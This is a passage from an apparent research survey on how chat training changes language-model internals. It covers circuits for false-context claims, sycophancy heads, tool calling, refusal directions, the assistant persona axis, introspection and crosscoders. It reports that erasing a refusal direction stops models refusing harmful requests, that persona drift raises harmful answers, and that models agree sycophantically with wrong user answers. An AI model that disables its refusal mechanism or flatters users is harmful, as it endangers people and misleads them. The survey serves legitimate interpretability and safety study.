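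One study compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on 764 prompts (870 for Gemma). Both versions received the same tokens with no chat template, so the template can't explain any difference between them. However, this meant running the instruct models outside their usual format.

The instruct models followed the false claim far less often than the base models did, and relied instead on what they had learned in pretraining. The difference almost disappeared when a longer passage supported the claim with invented details, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA.

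| Model family | Follows a terse false claim: base, instruct | Follows a coherent false passage: base, instruct | Head overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5%, 26.3% | 98.3%, 95.4% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5%, 22.0% | 100%, 87.8% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0%, 36.9% | 99.7%, 99.2% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues describe the change as scepticism towards short, unsupported contradictions, and they warn against treating it as a defence against well-written misinformation. Because all the injected claims were false, the experiment can't show whether the instruct models would also reject a true but unfamiliar fact stated in one short sentence. This matters for systems that look up recent information and paste it into the prompt. Part of the drop comes from instruct models giving neither answer, which Gemma did on no prompts before tuning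 and on 48 afterwards.

To compare the circuits, they measured how much a small change in each head's output changes the difference between the two answers' scores, and how strongly each head pushes the model towards each answer. The overlap figures are Jaccard indices, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two top-ten lists share eight heads, the index is $8/12 \approx 0.67$.

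The decision rule, fixed beforehand, combines the change in behaviour with the overlap in heads and in edges. If behaviour barely changes and the circuits match, the rule counts this as no change. A large change in behaviour with head overlap above 0.6 counts as gating, meaning that the model uses the same heads at different strengths. Rewiring requires a large change in behaviour with both head and edge overlap below 0.3. Within gating, high edge overlap indicates strict gating, and low edge overlap indicates gating with rewired edges. By this rule, Llama shows strict gating, while Qwen and Gemma show gating with intermediate edge overlap.

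They also switched heads off to check that the context heads helped cause the answer. Suppressing the top five context heads reduced how often the base models followed the false claim by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. In the instruct models, the reductions were 10, 12 and 34 points. But the instruct models followed the claim much less often to begin with, and the relative reductions were similar, at about 46, 64 and 95% for the base models and 38, 55 and 92% for the instruct models. Suppressing random sets of five late heads changed the rate by an average of at most 3 points. This is good evidence that context heads matter about as much after tuning as before.

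The thresholds are less meaningful. With lists of ten, the index can take only certain values, and the 0.6 threshold falls between seven shared heads (0.54) and eight (0.67). Qwen's base and instruct models share eight of their top ten context heads and seven of their top ten memory heads, which averages to the 0.60 in the table. With one fewer shared head on either list, Qwen would have fallen outside the gating band. Edge overlap depends even more on the length of the list. All three families score 0.67 on the top ten edges, which counts as high, but only 0.35 to 0.47 on the top 1,000.

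Every overlap is far above what random lists would give, but that is to be expected of two models that began with the same weights. A more useful baseline would be the overlap between lists from two halves of the prompts in a single model, which would show how much the lists vary when nothing has changed. If that overlap were 0.7, even Qwen's result would suggest near-complete preservation, but if it were 0.95, the same result would suggest a substantial change.

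The word "gating" also makes a claim about cause, namely that changed strengths in these heads produce the changed behaviour. Overlap and rank correlation show which heads matter most, and neither measures strength. Pandere and colleagues also gave each head a role index,

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are its pulls towards the context answer and the memory answer. Only two or three heads per family changed sign, and the average moved by less than 0.05. But a head whose two pulls both fall by half keeps the same index, so this measure can't detect a change in strength either. The decisive test would be to scale the base model's heads to the instruct model's strengths and see whether it starts rejecting the false claims. Pandere and colleagues leave patching between the models to future work. Their evidence justifies saying that chat training kept most of the same heads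 in charge of this decision, while gating remains a plausible account of how the decision changed.

### Sycophancy, instructions and tool calls

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring strength directly. It uses multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user states a wrong answer. The study patches each head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measures how much of the original preference returns, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, this identified two groups of heads: those up to layer 16 carry the stated opinion to the last token, and those from layer 17 on retrieve an answer already biased by that opinion.

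The early heads, which carry the user's opinion, and the late heads, which retrieve the answer, already exist in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads are the same in the two versions. The ten strongest late heads had an average effect of 0.118 in the instruct model and 0.117 in the base model. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct model averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Chat training seems to have amplified the early heads and left the late heads almost unchanged.

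Choosing the heads that are strongest in the instruct model slightly exaggerates the difference, since some will rank highly partly by chance. The slope across all early heads avoids this problem and indicates a smaller increase, with effects about 1.33 times as large in the instruct model (the slope for late heads is 1.01). The chat template may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues matched the wording of the opinion but used the template only for the instruct model. They compared only the base and final instruct models, so their result can't show whether preference training caused the increase, as the jump in sycophancy at OLMo 3's DPO stage might suggest. Seven shared heads out of ten corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.54, below the threshold that Pandere and colleagues set for gating, even though this is a clearer case of the same heads growing stronger.

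Following an instruction involves representing the task. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in the base, supervised and DPO versions of OLMo 2, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran the model on an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and saved the activations at its final punctuation mark. They then gave the model a filler token followed by an adjective, with no instruction, and replaced the filler token's activations with the saved ones. If the antonym rose in the model's ranking, the saved activations must have contained the instruction. They call these activations instruction vectors.

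The base models also form instruction vectors. A linear classifier could identify an instruction's task with over 98% accuracy in both base and post-trained versions. In all versions, patching two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, patching either layer alone might raise the answer's score by 0.1, while patching both raises it by 0.5. The other comparisons in this section can miss changes in how two places work together, because causal tracing and most head scores test one place at a time.

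Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that chat training lets a model use these vectors to select which later heads process the query, whereas a base model can build the vectors but can't use them this way. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the vectors. It comes from tracing the strongest attention paths in 1-billion-parameter models, without any intervention. One piece of evidence is that, on the antonym task, the most effective combinations of layers mostly involve layers 0 and 1 in the base model and layers 14 or 15, the last two, in the tuned models. The reported head-overlap scores compare two settings of the tracing method within each model, so they don't measure how far the tuned models' circuits differ from the base model's.

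A base model can also have information about which tool a request needs but fail to use it. Models call a tool, such as a weather lookup, by writing its name in a fixed format. For each tool, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations at the last prompt token over other requests for that tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On a standard function-calling benchmark, this method identified the right tool for 75% of requests in the Gemma 3 4B base model, although the model wrote the right name for only 3%. In the instruct version, the method identified the right tool for 74%, and the model wrote the right name for 92%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct calls rose from 10% in the base model to 90% in the instruct version.

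Base models' activations may reflect what a request is about rather than a choice of tool. Wu and colleagues found that a small text encoder, given only the request and nothing from inside either model, identified the right tool for 81% of requests. This weakens the case that base models already select the right tool internally and that chat training only teaches them to write the call. The gap between base and chat models in writing calls also isn't universal, since the Qwen 3 4B base model writes them well.

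Steering tests more directly whether a model uses its tool representation. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations at the last layer switched the Gemma 3 4B base model to the new tool in 48% of cases, compared with 83% for the instruct version. A call counted as correct if the tool name began correctly. For the 27B models, the rates were 84% for base and 100% for instruct. At that layer, the instruct models' steering directions also aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as the base models' with the direction that raises the target name's score. Chat training appears to strengthen the connection between the tool representation and the words the model writes, although the base and instruct versions again had different prompt formats.

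Wu and colleagues also used each Gemma 3 4B model's averages to read the other's activations, this time with the same format for both. In the middle layers, this preserved 78 to 93% of the accuracy achieved with each model's own averages. At the last layer, they could read the instruct model with 52% accuracy using the base model's averages, close to the 55% they got using the instruct model's own. But they could read the base model with only 31% accuracy using the instruct model's averages, compared with 57% using the base model's own. This resembles the asymmetry that Du and colleagues found for facts, though here it appears only near the output.

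### Which layers change most?

Older studies of fine-tuning found the largest changes in the upper layers, near the output. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead found that instruction tuning mainly changes the lower and middle layers, as Pandere and colleagues report.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "change". Let $h^B_\ell$ and $h^C_\ell$ be the base and chat models' activations after layer $\ell$, let $F^B_\ell$ and $F^C_\ell$ be what that layer adds in each model, and let $\Delta_\ell = h^C_\ell - h^B_\ell$. Then

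$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_{\ell-1} + \big[F^C_\ell(h^C_{\ell-1}) - F^B_\ell(h^C_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[F^B_\ell(h^C_{\ell-1}) - F^B_\ell(h^B_{\ell-1})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the change in the layer's weights, with its input held fixed. The second is the effect of the change in its input, with the weights held at their base-model values. If chat training doesn't change a layer's weights, the first bracket is zero, but the layer's output can still differ greatly between the models because its input can differ.

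Differences between the base and chat models' activations also accumulate across layers. If each of 32 layers adds a change of length 1 in a random direction, the total difference is about 1 after the first layer and $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ after the last. Measuring distances between activations would therefore make the upper layers appear to change most, even though every layer contributed equally. Comparing weights would not show this pattern, and measuring causal effects might give a different result from both.

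The recent circuit comparisons fit this picture better than they fit either side of the dispute. Pandere and colleagues found the heads that settle knowledge conflicts in the upper half of the network both before and after tuning, with the median layer shifting by at most two. They infer that tuning reweights these late heads without relocating them, but their measurements are equally consistent with the heads' own weights barely changing while their input from earlier layers changes. Chen and colleagues observed roughly this for sycophancy, where the amplified heads lie in the lower half of the network and the late heads have nearly the same effect as before. Tool calling shows the opposite pattern, since the representations transfer well in the middle layers and the clearest change is close to the output.

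Which mechanisms survive probably also varies between model families. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compares base and instruct versions of the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, focusing on the 30 directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens associated with each direction were the same in both versions, and a score of how tightly those tokens cluster changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, several directions associated with brackets and punctuation in the base model were associated with Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct version. This is a small comparison by a single author, and it covers only one part of the network.

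## What does chat training change in refusal and self-description?

A base model's direction for truth works almost unchanged in the chat model, but its direction for refusing harmful requests mostly doesn't. Still, base models already have a good part of what chat models use for refusal and self-description. One would most expect chat training to build something new for these two behaviors, because until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, web text contained few examples of an AI assistant declining a request or explaining what it was.

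### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and saved the activations at the template tokens that follow the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

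$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

Whatever the two sets share, such as being in English or being a question, cancels out.

Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The harmful requests covered many subjects, so the later layers seem to depend on a shared signal rather than a separate one for each kind of harm. These results don't explain much about how earlier layers detect that a request is harmful.

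More than one direction can produce a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along four directions and got refusals in different styles. Two directions can therefore differ and still both produce refusals, so it is risky to compare models only by the angle between their refusal directions.

Another difficulty is that $r$ contains everything that differs between the two sets. A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so the subtraction can't separate "this request is harmful" from "the reply will be a refusal". If a base model refuses only one harmful request in five, its "refusal direction" may mainly represent harmful subject matter.

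### Base models refuse too

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Only replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" counted as refusals, so the figures miss refusals worded differently. Small changes to a base model's prompt can also shift its refusal rate considerably.

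Kissane and colleagues computed one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then tested both in the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding either direction made the base model refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but it also began to refuse harmless ones. Erasing either direction removed most of the base model's refusals. For these two families, they conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

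The third family, LLaMA 1 7B and its chat version Vicuna, behaved differently. The base model refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Steering the base model with its own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", replies that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Erasing that direction barely changed the base model's refusal rate. In Vicuna, erasing the chat model's direction reduced refusals, but erasing the base model's direction did not.

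LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models whose pretraining web pages all predate ChatGPT. The others may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web, or from instruction data that developers mixed into pretraining. The documentation for Qwen 2, the version after Qwen 1.5, describes such data. The Qwen 1.5 base model also handled the official chat template without trouble, whereas the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers altered the template. If a base model has already seen thousands of chat transcripts, comparing it with its chat version will understate the effect of chat-style data.

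Contamination can't explain all refusals by base models. In a follow-up comment, Kissane and colleagues report that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, again often claiming incompetence. So a model can learn some tendency to refuse from ordinary text, but the well-targeted, chat-like refusals appeared mainly in the base models that may have seen chat data.

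### Do the base and chat directions match?

Du and colleagues moved directions the other way, from base models into chat models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the instruct model's. They also measured what share of 100 harmful requests each chat model refused after they erased a direction, and what share of 100 harmless requests it refused after they added the direction.

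| Chat model | Requests and intervention | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmful, erased | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmless, added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | harmful, erased | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | harmless, added | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | harmful, erased | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | harmless, added | 3% | 68% | 27% |

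The base model's direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too, but erasing the base direction in Qwen lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as erasing the chat model's own direction did. Qwen 1.5 is also the model whose base version could already handle the chat template.

The base direction's length may partly explain why adding it has a weak effect. Du and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, whereas Kissane and colleagues tuned a multiplier. If the base direction were a third as long as the chat model's, adding it would shift the activations a third as far, even if both pointed the same way. But erasing a direction doesn't depend on its length, and the base direction failed that test in Llama and Gemma.

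The low cosine similarity in Llama also warrants some caution because the base model got a plain "User:" and "Assistant:" prompt, the instruct model got its official template, and the most effective directions came from different token positions. Activations at different tokens differ for many reasons unrelated to refusal. For Gemma, the prompts were nearly identical and the directions came from the same layer and position, so its direction's failure to transfer is easier to interpret.

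Kissane and colleagues mostly tested whether the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, while Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's direction works in the chat model. This difference helps explain why the first study finds that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism and the second finds that it changes the refusal direction. In Gemma 2 9B, which both studies used, the chat direction worked in the base model, but the base direction mostly did not work in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues also moved a base direction into a chat model, from LLaMA 1 to Vicuna, and erasing it failed to suppress refusals there too.

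Both answers can be true if the chat model kept the old signal and added a new one. Suppose the base model refuses when its activation along the first axis reaches 1, and its refusal direction is $(1.5, 0)$. The chat model refuses when its activations along the two axes sum to at least 2, and its refusal direction is $(3, 3)$. Adding the chat direction to the base model contributes 3 along the first axis, which is above the threshold of 1, so the base model refuses. Adding the base direction to the chat model contributes only 1.5, so the chat model still answers. Removing only the old signal from the chat model's refusal direction would leave 3 units of the new one, so the model would still refuse.

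This account fits the Gemma results, but neither study tested it by splitting the chat direction into a part already present in the base model and a part added by chat training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pair with the low cosine similarity, neither study reports whether the chat direction works in the base model. The claim that refusal directions transfer only from chat to base therefore combines findings from two studies on partly different models.

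Du and colleagues also added the base direction to a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which then refused 85% of harmless requests. They suggest that later preference training made the instruct model less likely to refuse. The fine-tuned model can't show this, because it comes from the Tülu 3 project, which trained the same base model on its own data. It isn't an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model, so the difference between the two may come from their training data as much as from the stage of training.

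### Safety and the template tokens

The computation that leads a chat model to refuse may also happen at a particular place in the text. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) cites Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), who found that chat models' safety mechanisms tend to be anchored in the template region, the fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply.

A model might gather safety information at the template tokens because they come between the request and the reply, so they are the first place where it can evaluate the complete request and the last before it starts to answer. An activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the activations at "How do I kill" cannot reflect that the request may end with "a process in Linux".

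Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from those same template tokens, but this is weak support. Requests differ in length and wording, so only the template tokens line up across requests, and researchers would probably average there even if the decision happened earlier. Minder and colleagues provide better support. In their crosscoder, many of the latents labelled chat-only fired mainly on template tokens.

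A base model with no chat data in its pretraining has not learned to treat chat-template tokens as special. Chat training may well be what makes refusal depend on them, even if the ability to refuse is older. If so, comparing the two models on plain text may miss much of the chat model's safety mechanism.

### Which layers know the model's name?

Self-description is a simple test because a chat model needs a settled answer about who made it, which its base model lacks. In an informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's corresponding layers, a few at a time, and chatted with the hybrids. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunter tone.

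When asked who had trained it, an early hybrid of chat and base layers answered that it was ChatGPT, from OpenAI. The model called itself Gemma and named Google only after the replacement of base layers with chat layers had passed layers 20 to 25, close to the output of the 26-layer network. The researchers guess that the chat layers had already represented the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most common in their training text.

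On that reading, chat training puts the general idea of being an AI assistant in earlier layers than the specific name. However, the experiment was a side result without success rates or repeated trials. It is also confounded, because the base layers in a hybrid receive activations they were never trained to process. That mismatch could produce the wrong name even if the chat model's identity is already present halfway through. Replacing layers from the output end instead would help. If the last few chat layers on top of a base model were enough to produce "Gemma", the name would have to come from those layers.

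### The assistant among other characters

A base model can continue a text in anybody's voice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where a chat model's default character lies among the others it can play. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role, giving 1,200 replies for each role. Another language model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the replies that didn't play it at all. They averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the full and the partial replies, so a single role could yield two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors for each model.

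They then used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 axes captured 70% of the variation among roles. The first axis had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The order of roles along it was almost identical in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default replies lay 3% of the way in from the consultant end of this axis, but nearer the middle on the other leading axes.

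Their Assistant Axis is again a difference of means, this time the average activation on default replies minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\text{role } i}.$$

To see how much of this exists before chat training, Lu and colleagues gave the Gemma 2 27B base model the replies that the instruct version had written and repeated the analysis. The main axes were nearly identical, which they take as a sign that the instruct model inherits them from pretraining. But both models were given the same text, and any network that represents style would separate a bard's reply from a consultant's, since the two differ in vocabulary and rhythm. The result shows that the base model can distinguish these characters in text it is given, but not that it uses the same axes to set the voice of the text it generates.

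Steering gives firmer evidence. The researchers took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They sampled 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. When they steered towards the assistant end, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists, consultants or other helping professionals, and fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose. The traits the speakers described shifted towards friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, whereas Llama's became less creative and curious.

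These completions came from human characters, so Lu and colleagues infer that chat training starts from helpful human types that the base model already has and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. The claim about the starting point has direct support, because the axis changes what the base model writes. The claim about later associations rests on the contrast with how the chat model describes itself, and the study didn't trace when or how the new association forms.

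Chat training also doesn't seem to fix the model firmly at the assistant end. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering models further often produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

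Conversation can move a model along the same axis without any steering. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the assistant end on coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. Models that had moved further from the assistant end also tended to give more harmful answers to a later request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmfulness also depended on the character the model was playing. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far, but the demon's answers were more harmful.

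To test whether position on the axis causes such answers, Lu and colleagues set a floor $\tau$ under it. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation by

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

With a floor of 2, an activation that scores 0.5 gains 1.5 units along $v$, and one that scores 3 doesn't change. Applying a floor at several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to prompts that use role-play to elicit them by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The layers and floors came from a search over many settings for the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. The result still makes it likely that an activation's position along $v$ contributes to harmful behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

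### Can base models report on their own activations?

Chat models also describe their internal states, but they could easily make up such descriptions from human writing about introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could report a concept added to its activations. He computed a direction for each of 50 words by taking the model's activation on a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added one of these directions to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

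A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and said it noticed an injection before it had written the word. Otherwise, it could have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same directions during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the directions weren't simply pushing it towards agreement.

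Base models did much worse. They often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted this false-alarm rate from their success rate. He concludes that chat training is key to drawing out strong introspective awareness.

Different chat training on the same base model also changes the result. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals. Some of these gave many false alarms. But several older models did better in their helpful-only versions than in their released ones, apparently because the released versions tended to avoid the task. A low score can therefore reflect how a model answers as well as what it can detect. Lindsey also cautions that differences between the chat models might come from pretraining, later training, or both.

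The scoring penalizes a model that says yes too readily. A success requires naming the right concept, but on trials without an injection, any claim of an injected thought counts as a false alarm. Suppose a base model claims to notice something on 60% of trials without an injection and on 90% of trials with one, and names the right word on 40% of the latter. Its net score is $40 - 60 = -20$ points, even though the injection clearly changed its answers. Base models have learned to continue text, and a story in which the AI notices an injected thought is a natural continuation of a prompt about such thoughts. To tell whether a base model can't detect injections or is just continuing that story, one would need to compare how often it says yes with and without an injection, whatever word it names.

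## How does a crosscoder sort what two models share from what only one has?

Studies of refusal, truthfulness or sycophancy start from a behaviour that researchers suspect chat training has changed, but researchers can use a crosscoder without choosing a behaviour first. The crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents from the activations of both models. Researchers then sort the latents by how much each one contributes to reconstructing each model's activations.

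### Two activations, one list of strengths

For each token, the crosscoder takes in the base activation $h^B$ and the chat activation $h^C$ from one layer. Its encoder turns the pair into a single list of strengths:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^B \cdot h^B + e_j^C \cdot h^C + b_j\big).$$

Here $j$ indexes the latents. The vectors $e_j^B$ and $e_j^C$ weight the activations of the base and chat models, and the number $b_j$ sets how easily the latent fires. Training adjusts all three. Because $z_j$ depends on both models' activations, each latent has a single strength per token, which the two models share.

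The decoder then makes two reconstructions from that list. Each latent has a base decoder vector $d_j^B$ and a chat decoder vector $d_j^C$, and each model has a constant vector, $c^B$ or $c^C$, which the decoder adds on every token:

$$\hat h^B = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^B + c^B, \qquad \hat h^C = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^C + c^C .$$

Training lowers the average over tokens of

$$L = \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \|h^C - \hat h^C\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^C\|\big),$$

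where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. As Minder and colleagues show, a crosscoder is the same as an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end (4,608 numbers for Gemma 2 2B), except for the form of the penalty.

Suppose a crosscoder has a latent for French text, with $d_1^B = (4,0)$ and $d_1^C = (5,0)$, and a latent for refusal, with $d_2^B = (0,0)$ and $d_2^C = (0,5)$. On some token, the base activation is $(4,\,0.04)$, the chat activation is $(5,5)$, and both latents have strength 1. With the constant vectors at zero, the reconstructions are $(4,0)$ and $(5,5)$. The squared error is 0.0016, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1\,(4+5+0+5) = 1.4$. The refusal latent is chat-only because it adds nothing to the base reconstruction even when it fires.

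### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

A crosscoder gives each latent one decoder vector per model, and researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors to tell shared latents from chat-only ones. The lengths therefore need to vary, unlike in an ordinary SAE. The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation strength by its decoder lengths, so training can't reduce the penalty just by making activations weaker and decoder vectors longer.

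The penalty could instead treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^B\|^2 + \|d_j^C\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues found that this joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active latents. They still recommend the sum of the two lengths for finding latents that belong to one model. The sum also keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

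In the French and refusal example, the base activation has a faint component of 0.04 along the refusal axis, which could be noise or interference from other concepts. Giving the refusal latent a base decoder vector of length 0.04 would remove the remaining error of 0.0016. Under the sum, this vector adds $0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.004$ to the penalty, more than the error it removes, so the loss is lower if the base vector stays at zero. Under the joint length, which rises only from 5 to about 5.00016, the vector adds just 0.000016, so the loss is lower with it.

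With the joint length, a latent's base vector would shrink to exactly zero only if the latent's strength were unrelated to anything the other latents leave unexplained in the base activations. With thousands of overlapping directions, that will almost never happen. The joint length also penalizes one shared latent less than two single-model latents. At strength 1 and before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is 7.07 for one latent with length 5 in both models, and a total of 10 for two latents that each have length 5 in only one model. With the sum of the lengths, the penalty is 10 in both cases.

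The sum penalises a weak but real concept in the base model exactly as it penalises noise, so the crosscoder can also learn chat-only latents for concepts that both models have.

### The relative norm difference

Researchers turn the two lengths into one score, the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^C\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^C\|,\, \|d_j^B\|)}\right).$$

The score is 0 when only the base vector has any length, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 when only the chat vector has any length. Minder and colleagues label latents that score 0.1 or less as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or more as chat-only.

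| Base length | Chat length | Calculation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | ½ (1 + 5/5) | 1.0 | chat-only |
| 1 | 5 | ½ (1 + 4/5) | 0.9 | chat-only, at the cut-off |
| 4 | 5 | ½ (1 + 1/5) | 0.6 | shared, at the edge of the band |

When the chat vector is longer, the formula simplifies to $1 - \tfrac12 \|d_j^B\|/\|d_j^C\|$. A "chat-only" latent can therefore have a base vector up to one fifth as long as its chat vector, so the label covers concepts that are much weaker in the base model as well as concepts missing from it. Minder and colleagues also trained a variant with no penalty on the decoder lengths, and even its highest-scoring latent reached only 0.953, so its base vector was about 9% as long as its chat vector.

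The score does not depend on the directions of the two vectors. A latent with $d^B = (5,0)$ and $d^C = (0,5)$ scores 0.5 and counts as shared, although it adds perpendicular vectors to the two reconstructions. Researchers check for this by measuring the cosine similarity between each shared latent's two vectors.

### What counts as the same concept

Earlier work that used one dictionary for many layers of a network treated a concept as the same across layers if it had the same direction. A crosscoder instead matches concepts by when they are active, since each latent has one activation strength shared by both models but a direction for each model, and these directions can differ. If chat training only rotated the direction for French text, a single latent could still represent the concept in both models and would count as shared.

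This criterion causes trouble when both models have a concept but use it on different text. Suppose a refusal direction is active on 100 tokens in the base model, and on those 100 plus 900 others in the chat model. One latent can't describe both patterns. The crosscoder can use a shared latent for the 100 tokens and another latent, with no base vector, for the 900. The second latent is correctly chat-only in the sense that the base model doesn't use the concept on those 900 tokens, but the concept isn't new. A crosscoder therefore can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model now uses in more places, which Minder and colleagues list as an open limitation. This distinction is a large part of what researchers want to know about refusal, since some base models already show a weaker form of it.

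A crosscoder can compare two models that have no common origin, because it doesn't need their directions to match. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a standard five-layer network with a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights on each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations and found significantly fewer unique latents for the mixture-of-experts model than for the standard one.

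### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, and its base model. The relative lengths of the decoder vectors formed three obvious clusters: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, so the base-only and chat-only latents together made up at most 1% of the dictionary.

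This fits the hope that chat training makes a limited set of changes, but it is weak evidence. A count of latents gives the same weight to one that fires on every reply as to one that fires only on a rare word. The penalty also pushes decoder vectors to zero, so some clustering would appear even if the real differences between the models were gradual.

Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant unlike the ones Claude learned to have. One fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Plausibly, pretraining had taught the base model about older assistants, and chat training replaced this with a different idea of an assistant. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the latents found in only one model were not readily interpretable. They often found clear latents among those active on a particular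 token of interest, and they called the overall results mixed.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, offers a partial explanation. It reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire on many tokens and respond to several unrelated things. Limited space in the dictionary may be one cause. A chat-only latent reduces the error in one model instead of two, so it has to be useful on more tokens than a shared latent to be worth including, which it can do by combining several concepts.

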